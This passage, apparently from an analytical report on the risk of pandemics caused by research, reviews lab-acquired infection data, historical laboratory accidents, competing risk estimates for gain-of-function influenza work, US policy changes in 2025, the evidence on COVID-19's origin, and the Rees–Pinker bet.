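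Manheim and Lewis compiled a narrower dataset of 71 events from 1975 to 2016 involving pathogens that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards. It includes attacks, alleged weapons tests and missing specimens as well as infections. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 of the events as accidental exposures. About 30 of the 71 fall between 2002 and 2006, partly because a campaign group called the Sunshine Project requested safety records from American universities for 2003 to 2006. Many of the incidents would otherwise have stayed unknown.

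### How much goes unpublished

Canadian data allow a direct test of how complete the published record is. Blacksell and colleagues found three published infections in Canada over nearly 22 years, but the national system confirmed ten between 2016 and 2021 alone. At that rate, there would have been about 37 infections over the full period, twelve times the published number.

Underreporting may be worse elsewhere. Manheim and Lewis describe an anonymous survey of Belgian laboratories covering 2007 to 2012, which found 74 to 95 infections when only three were on the public record. Between 19 and 26 of the newly found infections involved the more dangerous pathogens that Belgian laboratories handle. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71 events in Manheim and Lewis's dataset. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023) concludes that few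 countries require laboratories to report accidents and that the published cases significantly understate the problem. Accidents can go unreported because workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing funding, and governments fear embarrassment.

Official systems also miss some cases. The Federal Select Agent Program reports no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 from work with select agents in regulated laboratories. But Malcolm Casadaban, a researcher at the University of Chicago, died of plague in 2009 after working with a weakened strain of the bacterium that the programme's rules exempted.

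Accounting for unpublished infections should raise the estimated pandemic risk by less than a factor of twelve. Large outbreaks are harder to hide than single infections, so the undercount is probably much smaller for them. The unpublished infections also led to no known pandemic, so counting them should lower the estimated chance that any one infection spreads. This partly offsets the higher infection rate when the two are multiplied.

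### Accidents that reached the public

In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox and died. Her mother also caught it but survived. Parker worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory but apparently never entered it, so health checks on the laboratory's staff would have missed her. Investigators never established how the virus reached her.

The following year, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air after workers removed a filter for cleaning. Manheim and Lewis report more than 100 deaths, while a 1994 investigation in *Science* documented at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders did not learn the real cause for more than a decade. The accident could not have started a pandemic, because anthrax does not normally pass from person to person.

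SARS is a better guide to pandemic risk than pathogens that do not spread between people. After the 2003 epidemic ended, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing within nine months. Blacksell and colleagues list one case in Singapore, where 84 people were exposed, and one in Taiwan, where 74 were. In Beijing there were 11 cases among 747 people exposed, and the mother of one researcher died. One of the three escapes spread to other people, and none spread out of control. Three escapes are too few to be reassuring, because the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of uncontrolled spread is still 63 percent. SARS was also easier to contain than influenza, since patients were most infectious after they became visibly ill.

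Foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright, in southern England, in August 2007. Contaminated wastewater had very probably leaked from the old drains of two neighbouring facilities that worked with the virus. The drains carried waste that still required the highest level of containment, but nobody had inspected or maintained them properly. Farmers lost herds at four sites, and Britain could not export meat normally for months.

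The largest accident on Blacksell and colleagues' list happened in 2019 at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China. The factory had used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* bacteria infected 10,528 people, 34 times as many as in all 94 infection reports combined. But *Brucella* very rarely passes between people, so the outbreak could not sustain itself. The number of people infected in an accident is therefore a poor measure of how close it came to causing a pandemic. Like the Cutter vaccine accident, the Lanzhou accident was a manufacturing failure, not a research accident.

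### The 1977 influenza

The first known cases of the 1977 H1N1 influenza appeared in northern China in May, and the Soviet Union reported the disease in November. H1N1 viruses had not circulated in people since 1957. Older people mostly escaped illness because they still had some immunity from earlier exposure to similar viruses.

The genes of the 1977 influenza virus closely matched those of strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so 27 years of circulation in people or animals should have produced many more differences. The obvious explanation is that the virus was frozen during those years. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action reintroduced it, although exactly how is unknown.

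The best evidence for a vaccine trial is indirect. Researchers in China and the Soviet Union were testing live influenza vaccines, which contain weakened virus, and a 1976 swine influenza scare in the United States had revived interest in H1N1. Some samples of the 1977 virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, a common trait in weakened vaccine strains. The virus also appeared in several parts of northern China at almost the same time, which fits a trial with many participants better than a single infected worker. In 2004 the virologist Peter Palese wrote that a Chinese colleague, Chi-Ming Chu, had told him about a trial in which several thousand military recruits received live H1N1 virus. Palese acknowledged that there was no hard evidence, and nobody has published records of the trial.

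An escape from a laboratory would explain the frozen virus equally well. Virologists kept old strains for comparison, and laboratories took far fewer precautions with influenza then than they do now. The laboratories concerned told the World Health Organization that they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. Their denials are some evidence against an escape, but they had obvious reasons to deny an accident, and a laboratory may not notice that a worker has caught a virus and taken it home. Deliberate release, which Manheim and Lewis also mention as a possibility, seems the least likely explanation, because a mild virus to which many adults were immune would have made a poor weapon.

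A vaccine trial looks somewhat more probable than a laboratory escape as the cause of the 1977 event. If a trial was responsible, the event is weak evidence of how often viruses escape from laboratories. Fouchier (2015) argues in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that nobody can conclude from the event that a virus escaped from a modern high-containment laboratory. That is correct, but it is no reason to drop the event from the total, because vaccine trials are also research.

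One research-related pandemic in 76 years gives an annual probability of 1.3 percent for a pandemic of any size, with a 95 percent interval of 0.03 to 7 percent. The 1977 pandemic seems very likely to have killed fewer than 10 million people, because the illness was so mild. If so, no research-related pandemic has reached that toll, leaving aside the disputed case of COVID-19. Counting zero events gives a working estimate of 0.5 percent a year, with an upper bound of 3.9 percent.

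A near miss in 2004 and 2005 makes it harder to blame what happened in 1977 solely on the laxer safety practices of the time. A company that supplied samples to test laboratories' diagnostic skills included the influenza strain behind the 1957 pandemic instead of a harmless one. The samples went to 2,750 laboratories in the United States and 3,747 elsewhere. No infections followed, but most younger people had no immunity to that type of virus because it had stopped circulating in 1968.

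### Two estimates for one kind of laboratory

The main dispute over pandemic risk is about experiments that make animal influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. Supporters think such work helps scientists recognise dangerous natural strains. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

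Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with an illustrative calculation. US accident records for laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest of four levels of protection, showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infection with a transmissible influenza virus would spread worldwide, which gave a pandemic risk of 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year.

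They also used data from laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. With the same chance of spread, this gives a pandemic risk of 0.05 to 0.6 percent per full-time worker per year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the death toll by assuming that 24 to 38 percent of 7 billion people would catch the virus and that 1 to 60 percent of those infected would die. They give a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but multiplying their inputs gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million is probably a slip for 20 million, because their lowest expected toll, 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, is what a 0.01 percent risk of 20 million deaths gives. With these inputs, any such pandemic would pass a threshold of 10 million deaths.

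They expected others to challenge the numbers, because most of the disputed work takes place in laboratories with stronger protection than ordinary BSL-3, and a virus that spreads between laboratory animals may not spread between people. But the four infections all occurred in BSL-3 laboratories, while the 2,044 laboratory-years also include laboratories at other levels, so the true BSL-3 rate must be higher than 0.2 percent.

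Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam carries out this kind of research, used the same US records to estimate a much lower risk, less than one infection with onward spread every 33 billion years in a laboratory with ten workers. He started with the risk per worker and reduced it step by step to reflect his laboratory's precautions.

### The inputs behind the gap

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Multiplying the differences in the last column of this table reproduces the gap:

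| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded infections | 4 | fewer than 1, since none involved a virus | 4× |
| Workers per laboratory | about 34, the US average | 10 | 3.4× |
| Special containment and training | no adjustment | risk ten times lower | 10× |
| Vaccination of workers | no adjustment | 65% protection | 2.9× |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | no adjustment | 80% protection | 5× |
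| Virus shed by a treated worker | no adjustment | one hundredth | 100× |
| Quarantine after an exposure | no adjustment | one hundredth of the contacts | 100× |
| Spread of the modified virus in people | like pandemic influenza | half as easily | 2× |

The first five rows lower the chance of an infection by a factor of about 2,000, and the last three lower the chance of onward spread by a factor of 20,000. Fouchier says that nobody has measured the effect of the special containment, and assumes a factor of ten as a cautious guess. The two factors of 100 reduce the estimated risk far more, but the evidence for them is also thin.

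Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, contest nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. Their most damaging objection is that quarantine and prompt treatment only work if somebody notices the exposure, and the calculation doesn't allow for exposures that nobody notices. In many past laboratory infections, nobody could identify an accident. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, these measures can lower the risk at most tenfold, however well they work in the other nine cases. Based on the simulation by Merler and colleagues, they put the chance of such scenarios at around 5 to 15 percent.

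They consider a 100-fold reduction in virus shedding too optimistic, even for a worker whose infection is noticed. They estimate from clinical studies that antiviral drugs make a patient about five times less infectious and that a well-matched vaccine might add a factor of 1.7, for a combined factor of about eight. The reduction also depends on whether the drugs and vaccine work against the modified strain, and researchers cannot know that before they create it.

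They also object that the lack of recorded viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the true rate is below one in 2,044. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 percent a year, which is almost as high as their original estimate of 0.2 percent. Fouchier adds that nobody recorded an infection during a decade of these transmission studies. But even if 14 laboratories had done the work throughout, that would be only 140 laboratory-years, which is too few to distinguish between the two estimates because the upper bound would be 2 percent a year.

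Fouchier's discounts for vaccines and drugs may also count the same protection twice. Many of the workers behind the US accident records already had vaccines or prompt treatment, so the infection rate partly reflects that protection. Accidents can also happen after material leaves the high-containment laboratory, when its airtight cabinets no longer protect people. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported three incidents in which staff removed dangerous material from high containment because they wrongly believed it was safe or did not know that it contained a dangerous virus.

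Fouchier's argument about the virus itself is stronger. Adapting a virus to one animal can weaken it in others, and he makes a modest allowance for this by halving the estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that scientists justified the experiments by saying that results in ferrets would help predict the threat to people. They accept that the virus might be weaker in people and that this lowers the risk somewhat. They give an example in which only a quarter of the strains are dangerous to people, which would divide the estimate by four.

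Replacing the two factors of 100 with a single factor of ten shrinks the gap from 40 million to about 40,000. Removing the discounts for vaccines and drugs and applying the rule of three brings it down to about 900. For a laboratory with precautions like those in Rotterdam, the pandemic risk would then be between one in 10 million and one in 800,000 per year. Even this range may understate the risk, because the higher starting estimates of spread already include some effort to contain the outbreak.

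A calculation may also be wrong. If there were a 1 percent chance that Fouchier's safeguards fail in some way he has not foreseen, and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures then apply, the risk would be one in a million to one in 100,000 per laboratory-year. His one in 33 billion would add almost nothing to it. A very small estimate therefore needs evidence that the model itself is reliable, and a series of assumed reductions cannot provide that.

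In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) compared Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year with the rate of 2 in 1,000 from US records. Fouchier (2015) replied in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* that Klotz offered no scientific basis for adjusting the figure to reflect the safety measures. This is a fair complaint about Klotz's comparison, because the safety measures must have some effect, but it also applies to Fouchier's own factor of ten.

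### The Gryphon Scientific assessment

During the funding pause, the US National Institutes of Health paid for an independent assessment. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that Gryphon Scientific, an analysis company, received the $1.1 million contract. The eight-month study covered accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits, according to Casagrande's *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016). It estimated how much riskier modified viruses are than unmodified ones. Such a comparison can show that one experiment is ten times as dangerous as another without showing how dangerous either is.

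Other analysts nevertheless used Gryphon's work to estimate absolute risks, and got quite different numbers. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites a 0.002 to 0.1 percent annual probability that an accident in this research in the United States causes a pandemic. It doubles that figure to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four to cover the whole world, assuming a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. Without the doubling, the worldwide estimate for accidents alone is 0.008 to 0.4 percent a year.

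In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2016), Klotz relied largely on Gryphon's inputs to calculate a pandemic probability of 1.8 in 100,000 for ten laboratories working for ten years. This is equivalent to one in 5.6 million per laboratory per year. Mistaking the original figure for the yearly risk from all ten laboratories would overstate the risk tenfold, and mistaking it for the yearly risk from one laboratory would overstate it a hundredfold. Klotz's estimate covers only infected workers and one kind of modified bird influenza, which may explain part of the difference from the national estimate.

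*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories that did this kind of influenza work as of 2017. Applying each estimate to all 14 gives:

| Estimate | Pandemic risk per laboratory-year | Yearly risk from 14 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 700 to 1 in 70 |
| Klotz, with Gryphon's inputs | 1 in 5.6 million | 1 in 400,000 |
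| Fouchier | less than 1 in 33 billion | less than 1 in 2.4 billion |

Fouchier's figure applies only to laboratories with precautions that match his own, so the last row understates the risk from any of the other 13 laboratories with weaker ones. Multiplying Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate by the number of BSL-3 laboratories in the world would overstate the risk. Merler and colleagues cite 1,362 in the United States alone in 2008, but most of them do not create transmissible influenza viruses.

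### A working estimate

For a middle estimate, we can multiply the recorded infection rate of 0.2 percent by the 10 to 20 percent chance of uncontrolled spread that Lipsitch and Inglesby take from the simulation by Merler and colleagues. The result is 0.02 to 0.04 percent per laboratory-year, or 0.3 to 0.5 percent a year across 14 laboratories. If only a quarter of the modified strains were dangerous to people, the total would be roughly 0.1 percent. Strong precautions could lower it much further.

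The total risk includes not only influenza experiments but also other viruses, vaccine trials, field sampling and leaks that don't infect a worker first. An estimate from the historical record, which covers all of these, is 0.5 percent a year for a pandemic with at least 10 million deaths. However, that figure comes from a formula used when no events have been observed, and it is weak evidence about present conditions. Leaving COVID-19 aside, 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year is a reasonable working estimate for a research-related pandemic of that size, though anything from 0.01 to 1 percent is defensible.

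Better data on infections would narrow this range only slightly, since the US and Canadian rates are already fairly close. The chance that an infection spreads is much harder to measure because researchers have few relevant cases to study. The risk also depends on the number of laboratories doing the riskiest work, which governments can change.

### US rules since May 2025

The United States has added to its oversight of laboratories over time. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024) describes national safety guidelines for laboratories, the Federal Select Agent Program and separate guidelines for genetic engineering research. In 2024 the government issued a further policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, requiring extra review of research that could produce pathogens with greater pandemic potential.

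On 5 May 2025 President Trump went further, signing an executive order that directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. The order also suspended federal funding for such research within the United States until a new policy was in place. The White House science office had 120 days, until early September 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years.

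The order gave officials 180 days to propose a way to limit and track privately funded research, including new laws if existing powers proved too weak, but it did not itself ban that research. It also may not cover accidents with unmodified pathogens, like the SARS escapes, because it concerns experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that a quarter of the riskiest research takes place in the United States. If so, stopping all US work would remove at most a quarter of the worldwide risk from these experiments. The reduction would be smaller if the work moved abroad, although the order's limits on foreign funding could offset this. Because the suspension lasts only until a new policy replaces it, anyone estimating the risk for a particular year should first check which rules are in force and how many laboratories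 are still doing the work.

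## Counting COVID-19 when its origin is disputed

The estimates for natural pandemics assumed that COVID-19 came from nature, and the estimates for research-related pandemics left it out. These choices bias the comparison because they attribute no part of the deadliest sudden pandemic since 1918 to research. A fairer method assigns a probability to each explanation and divides the pandemic between the two categories accordingly.

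Because research-related origins include infections during field sampling, someone can think genetic engineering very unlikely and still give research a substantial chance.

### Evidence from the Wuhan market

Most of the evidence for a natural origin comes from the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. The fullest official review is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by its Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Chinese authorities identified 174 people in Wuhan who fell ill with COVID-19 in 2019. Of those whose movements they knew, 33 percent had a link to the Huanan market, 23 percent to another market and 45 percent to no market. Even patients without a link to the Huanan market tended to live near it.

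After the market closed on 1 January 2020, investigators took 923 samples from its stalls, equipment and drains, and 73 contained the virus. Some of the positive samples came from stalls that also had genetic traces of raccoon dogs and other animals that can catch it. SAGO considers this the most compelling evidence of a possible spillover. The samples show that susceptible animals had been in those stalls, but not that the animals were infected, because an infected trader could have left the virus there.

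The early human cases also fall into two slightly different genetic lineages. Analyses that SAGO cites conclude that the virus probably entered the human population more than once. Two introductions within a few weeks would be easier to explain by a supply of infected animals than by a single accident. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) asserts that all cases stem from one introduction and treats this as evidence of a leak. A single introduction would weaken the case for a natural origin, but it would be only weak evidence of an accident, since one infected animal can also start an epidemic.

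Investigators tested 457 animals in and around the market, and all were negative. But they tested few of the species most likely to carry the virus, and traders had probably removed many animals by then. The cluster of cases may also partly reflect one early definition of the disease, which made it easier to count patients with a link to the market. A crowded market could also have amplified an epidemic that began elsewhere.

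### Evidence for a research accident

The argument for a research accident starts with the location of the outbreak. Wuhan is home to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on SARS-like viruses, which had stored a bat virus that shares 96.1 percent of its genome with the pandemic virus. Neither that virus nor a closer one from bats in Laos (96.8 percent) is similar enough to be the direct source. But the institute's collection shows that its scientists worked with the same family of viruses.

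The pandemic virus also has a furin cleavage site, a short feature that helps it infect human cells. None of its known close relatives has one. The science writer Matt Ridley, who argues for a leak, points out that the year before the outbreak, Wuhan scientists had joined a plan to add such a site to a related bat virus. The funder rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead. The White House claims that the virus has a characteristic "not found in nature". If it means this site, the claim is misleading, because similar sites occur naturally in other coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS. SAGO thinks natural evolution readily explains the site, but accepts that the biological data don't refute a man-made origin.

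Scientists found that people caught SARS from civets and MERS from camels, but they have not identified an animal source for COVID-19. The lack of a known source would be stronger evidence for a laboratory accident if investigators had searched thoroughly, but SAGO has seen no systematic tests of the farms that supplied the market.

China has refused to give WHO the health records of laboratory staff or any safety audits. The government could be hiding an accident, but it might be equally reluctant to expose an illegal wildlife trade. In 2021 US intelligence agencies thought China's behaviour partly reflected its own uncertainty about what an investigation would find. In 2023 they reported no direct evidence that a Wuhan laboratory had a safety incident or held the virus before the pandemic. Several researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology reportedly fell ill in autumn 2019, but their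 symptoms were also consistent with seasonal illness.

### Official judgements

SAGO concluded in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggests a natural spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. It could not rule out a research accident. It found no good evidence that the virus was deliberately manipulated or that it arrived on frozen imports, as the Chinese government has theorized. Three members asked to keep their names off the report, and a fourth resigned two weeks before publication. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members stood by the finding that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source.

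SAGO's conclusion is hard to turn into a probability because the two explanations have not been examined equally. Scientists can openly study viral genomes and market samples, but the best evidence for or against an accident would be in laboratory records that outsiders have never seen. A natural origin could therefore be "best supported by the available evidence" whether its probability is 60 percent or 95 percent.

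US intelligence agencies are split:

| Body | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Natural | Low, as of 2021 |
| FBI | Laboratory-associated incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory-associated incident | Low |
| CIA | Laboratory | Low |
| One other agency | Undecided, as of 2023 | – |

The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it released its judgement that a laboratory origin was more likely. Fortune (2025) reported that the change did not come from new intelligence. In these assessments, confidence describes the quality of the information, not the probability, so a low-confidence judgement in favour of a laboratory might mean a 55 percent chance. An analyst should not count the agencies' judgements as separate votes, because the agencies draw on much of the same material. They all agree that the virus was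 not a biological weapon, and almost all agree that nobody engineered it.

The debate intensified in 2026. *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026) reports that Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's COVID-19 response, now thinks a leak from the Wuhan institute is the most likely explanation. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* covers a dispute over how Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease expert, influenced the intelligence review. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reported that the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the debate again in July. If the accusation against Fauci is true, it is a reason to trust the earlier official judgements less, but not direct evidence of how the first person caught the virus.

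### Forecasters and Bayesian estimates

Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) surveyed more than 50 superforecasters, people who have a measured record of accurate predictions across many subjects, though most are not virologists. Together they gave a natural origin a 74 percent chance, which leaves 26 percent for a research accident and everything else.

In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reported that a new poll of superforecasters favoured a natural origin at about the same rate. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, won $250,000 by betting that such polls would not swing towards a laboratory leak. He admits that he was betting partly on people seldom changing their minds without decisive evidence, which rarely appears four to six years after an event. The steady polls therefore don't show that the forecasters were right.

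The Money Illusion's *What do the smartest people think?* quotes Alexander's odds as 90 to 10 for a natural origin. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, concludes that the odds strongly favour a research-related origin. Both use Bayesian reasoning, which starts with the odds before seeing the evidence and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each observation. This ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other.

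Weissman's main observations are the type of virus, the city, the missing animal host, an unusual pattern of early evolution and two features of the genome. Small disagreements about how much each observation favors a research origin can add up to a large difference in the result. If six independent observations were each twice as likely under a research origin, they would multiply the odds by 64. If each were 1.5 times as likely, they would multiply the odds by only about 11. The choice of observations matters just as much, and Weissman's list leaves out the cluster of cases around the market. He compares a broad natural hypothesis with a specific research scenario based on known work and grant proposals. A specific scenario can fit the facts very well, but its starting odds should be lower because it covers fewer possibilities. Weissman finds that the odds still favor a research origin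 fairly strongly when he allows for uncertainty about the starting odds. In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, he also disputes Alexander's reasoning.

A range of 0.1 to 0.9 for the probability of a research-related origin covers most of these views. An analyst who defers to the superforecasters could reasonably use about 0.25, but the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in any single figure.

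### Splitting the count

Let p be the probability that COVID-19 was research-related. For the 1977 influenza, whose virus had probably spent decades in a freezer, set the same probability at 0.9 for illustration. The other three pandemics since 1950 were natural. Over 76 years, the yearly rates are:

research-related rate = (0.9 + p) ÷ 76

natural rate = (3 + 0.1 + 1 − p) ÷ 76

Excluding HIV, COVID-19 is the only pandemic in this count with more than 10 million deaths, so the rates are p ÷ 76 and (1 − p) ÷ 76.

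| p | Research-related, any size | Natural, any size | Research-related, over 10 million deaths | Natural, over 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 5.3% | 0.13% | 1.18% |
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 0.79% | 0.53% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 4.2% | 1.18% | 0.13% |

For pandemics of any size, the dispute has little effect on the estimates. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 nearly doubles the research-related rate, but this shift is much smaller than the uncertainty from having so few events. Natural pandemics remain more frequent throughout. Even if COVID-19 certainly came from research (p = 1), the count would be 3.1 natural pandemics and 1.9 research-related ones. The total is always five, so the method never counts COVID-19 twice.

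For pandemics with more than 10 million deaths, the comparison depends almost entirely on COVID-19's origin. If p, the probability that the origin was research-related, is 0.1, natural pandemics are nine times as frequent as research-related ones. If p is 0.9, they are one-ninth as frequent. If only reported deaths were counted, which had passed 7 million by May 2023, COVID-19 would fall below the threshold and neither column would contain any event.

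The ninefold difference is exaggerated, because splitting a single event between the two categories treats a category with no events as having almost no risk. With the working estimate of 0.5 percent a year for such a category, the rates are 1.3 percent for natural pandemics and 0.5 percent for research-related ones if COVID-19 was natural, and the reverse if it came from research. Weighting these two cases by p, the probability of a research origin, gives a research-related rate of 0.6 percent when p is 0.1, 0.7 percent when p is 0.25 and 1.2 percent when p is 0.9. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the natural rate falls from 1.2 to 0.6 percent, so it goes from about twice the research-related rate to about half of it.

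A longer record also makes the natural estimate less sensitive to p. Starting the count in 1900 adds the 1918 influenza and gives a natural rate of (2 − p) ÷ 126, which falls from 1.5 percent to 0.9 percent as p rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A longer record helps the research-related estimate much less, because very little research on dangerous viruses existed in 1900. The dispute therefore matters more for estimates of research accidents than for estimates of natural pandemics.

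### How much the answer should change an estimate

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against learning from dramatic events*, Alexander argues that someone whose probabilities match how often things happen should change their estimates only a little on learning where COVID-19 came from. In his example, a person gives even odds to two theories, one that puts the chance of a pandemic from a laboratory leak at 33 percent per decade and one that puts it at 10 percent, so their overall estimate is about 21 percent.

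If a leak caused COVID-19, the probability of the first theory rises from 50 to about 76 percent, because a leak was more likely under that theory. The estimate for the next decade rises to 27.5 percent. If COVID-19 was natural, the estimate falls to about 20 percent. Alexander concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5 percent should probably also ban it at 20 percent.

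The result depends heavily on the starting beliefs. If m is the average of those beliefs and v is their variance, a measure of how widely they are spread, then a confirmed leak raises the estimate from m to m + v/m. This table applies Alexander's method to other readers, all of whom treat COVID-19 as one observation from a single decade:

| Starting beliefs | Chance per decade before | If research-related | If natural |
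|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's example: 10% or 33%, even odds | 21.5% | 27.7% | 19.8% |
| Alarmed: 30% or 50%, even odds | 40% | 42.5% | 38.3% |
| Doubtful: 90% sure it is 1%, otherwise 20% | 2.9% | 14.1% | 2.6% |
| Dismissive: 99% sure it is 0.1%, otherwise 20% | 0.3% | 13.4% | 0.26% |
| Over 10 million deaths: 0.1% or 0.5% a year, even odds | 2.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

Alexander is right about people who already took leaks seriously. But proof of a leak should raise the doubtful reader's estimate nearly fivefold and the dismissive reader's about 45-fold. His own exceptions include events that seemed so unlikely that a single case justifies a large update. He also accepts that a dramatic event can reveal a flaw in someone's model. If investigators traced COVID-19 to a routine procedure that everyone had thought safe, the details could matter more than the extra pandemic in the count.

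A commenter on Astral Codex Ten said that many people had never estimated how often laboratories leak, so proof that COVID-19 came from a leak would be a major discovery for them. Alexander's advice therefore suits biosafety analysts better than the general public. He thinks dramatic events matter mainly because they help people who already share a concern to act together.

Proof of a natural origin, by contrast, should change almost nobody's estimate by much, as the last column shows. Even fairly pessimistic people would expect most decades to pass without a research-related pandemic, so such proof would not show that laboratories are safe.

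The last row shows why the raw count of events above 10 million deaths changes much more than a careful analyst's estimate should. The count uses no outside information, so one event dominates it. An analyst who has studied infection rates and the chance of onward spread already has an estimate, which the new event only adjusts. With the even odds in the table, proof of a research origin raises that estimate by a little under half. A more uncertain starting estimate would justify a larger change.

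Nobody has proof of COVID-19's origin, which creates a risk of circular reasoning. Someone who believes lab leaks are very rare will rightly demand strong evidence before attributing COVID-19 to one, and so will choose a low p, the probability that it came from a leak. If they then use that p to show that leaks are rare, they have counted their starting belief twice. An analyst should state the base rate that went into p and not present the resulting rate as an independent check on that base rate.

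Even a small update can noticeably change the number of expected deaths. If each leak pandemic killed 20 million people, a 20 percent chance of one per decade would mean about 400,000 expected deaths a year, and a 27.5 percent chance would mean about 550,000. That difference might not affect whether to restrict dangerous research, but it could affect how much to spend on making it safer.

### The Rees–Pinker bet

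The astronomer Martin Rees predicted that one act of bioterror or "bioerror", an accident with the same effect as an attack, would cause a million casualties in the space of six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the two wrote together, describes how Pinker, a psychologist, accepted the bet in 2017. The stake was $400, to go to charity.

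Rees worried that biotechnology was giving more people the means to cause a disaster, and that no regulation could stop all of them. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He also argued that any extreme kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely.

COVID-19 easily caused enough casualties to meet the bet's threshold. Ridley counts 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone, and under the terms Ostertag quotes in *All We Have Is Each Other*, casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment. The winner therefore depended entirely on the pandemic's origin. When the bet came due in January 2021, both men agreed to wait for better evidence.

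In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on how to settle their bet. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Shortly before the deadline, Ridley expected Pinker to win because none of the agencies had taken that position. Pinker himself then put the probability of a leak at 0.6, but the result depended on what the agencies were willing to state in public. The CIA's judgement came a few weeks after the deadline and would not have counted anyway, because the CIA is not a public health agency.

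The outcome would also be a poor test of either man's forecast. At a rate of 1.3 percent a year, the chance of a research-related pandemic in the four years from 2017 to 2020 is 5 percent, so betting against one at even odds was sensible, whatever the origin of COVID-19. And because the bet covered accidents as well as attacks, Rees could win it through a laboratory accident, which would not support his fear of a lone attacker.

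### What holds under either origin

Whatever its origin, COVID-19 shows how much harm one outbreak can do. WHO estimates that it killed at least 20 million people, and it caused economic losses of at least $11 trillion to $16 trillion. It also spread quickly. Genetic studies date the first human infection to around 18 November 2019, and each early patient in Wuhan infected roughly two to four others on average. By the third week of January, deaths from all causes in the city were rising rapidly. By the end of June, the virus had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths worldwide.

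In one main explanation of COVID-19's origin, the virus came from wild animals, probably through the wildlife trade. In the other, professional scientists had an accident, years before today's LLMs existed. Neither involves an amateur or AI, so the count of pandemics started by low-capability actors remains zero. COVID-19 therefore gives some idea of how many people a successful attack with a transmissible pathogen might kill, but not of how many people would attempt one or how often they would succeed.

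## Counting attacks by individuals and small groups

No known pandemic began with an attack by an individual or small group, so the evidence about such attackers comes from much smaller events, mostly hoaxes, poisonings and failed plots. Researchers have collected several hundred of these, but very few look like attempts to start an epidemic.

### The datasets

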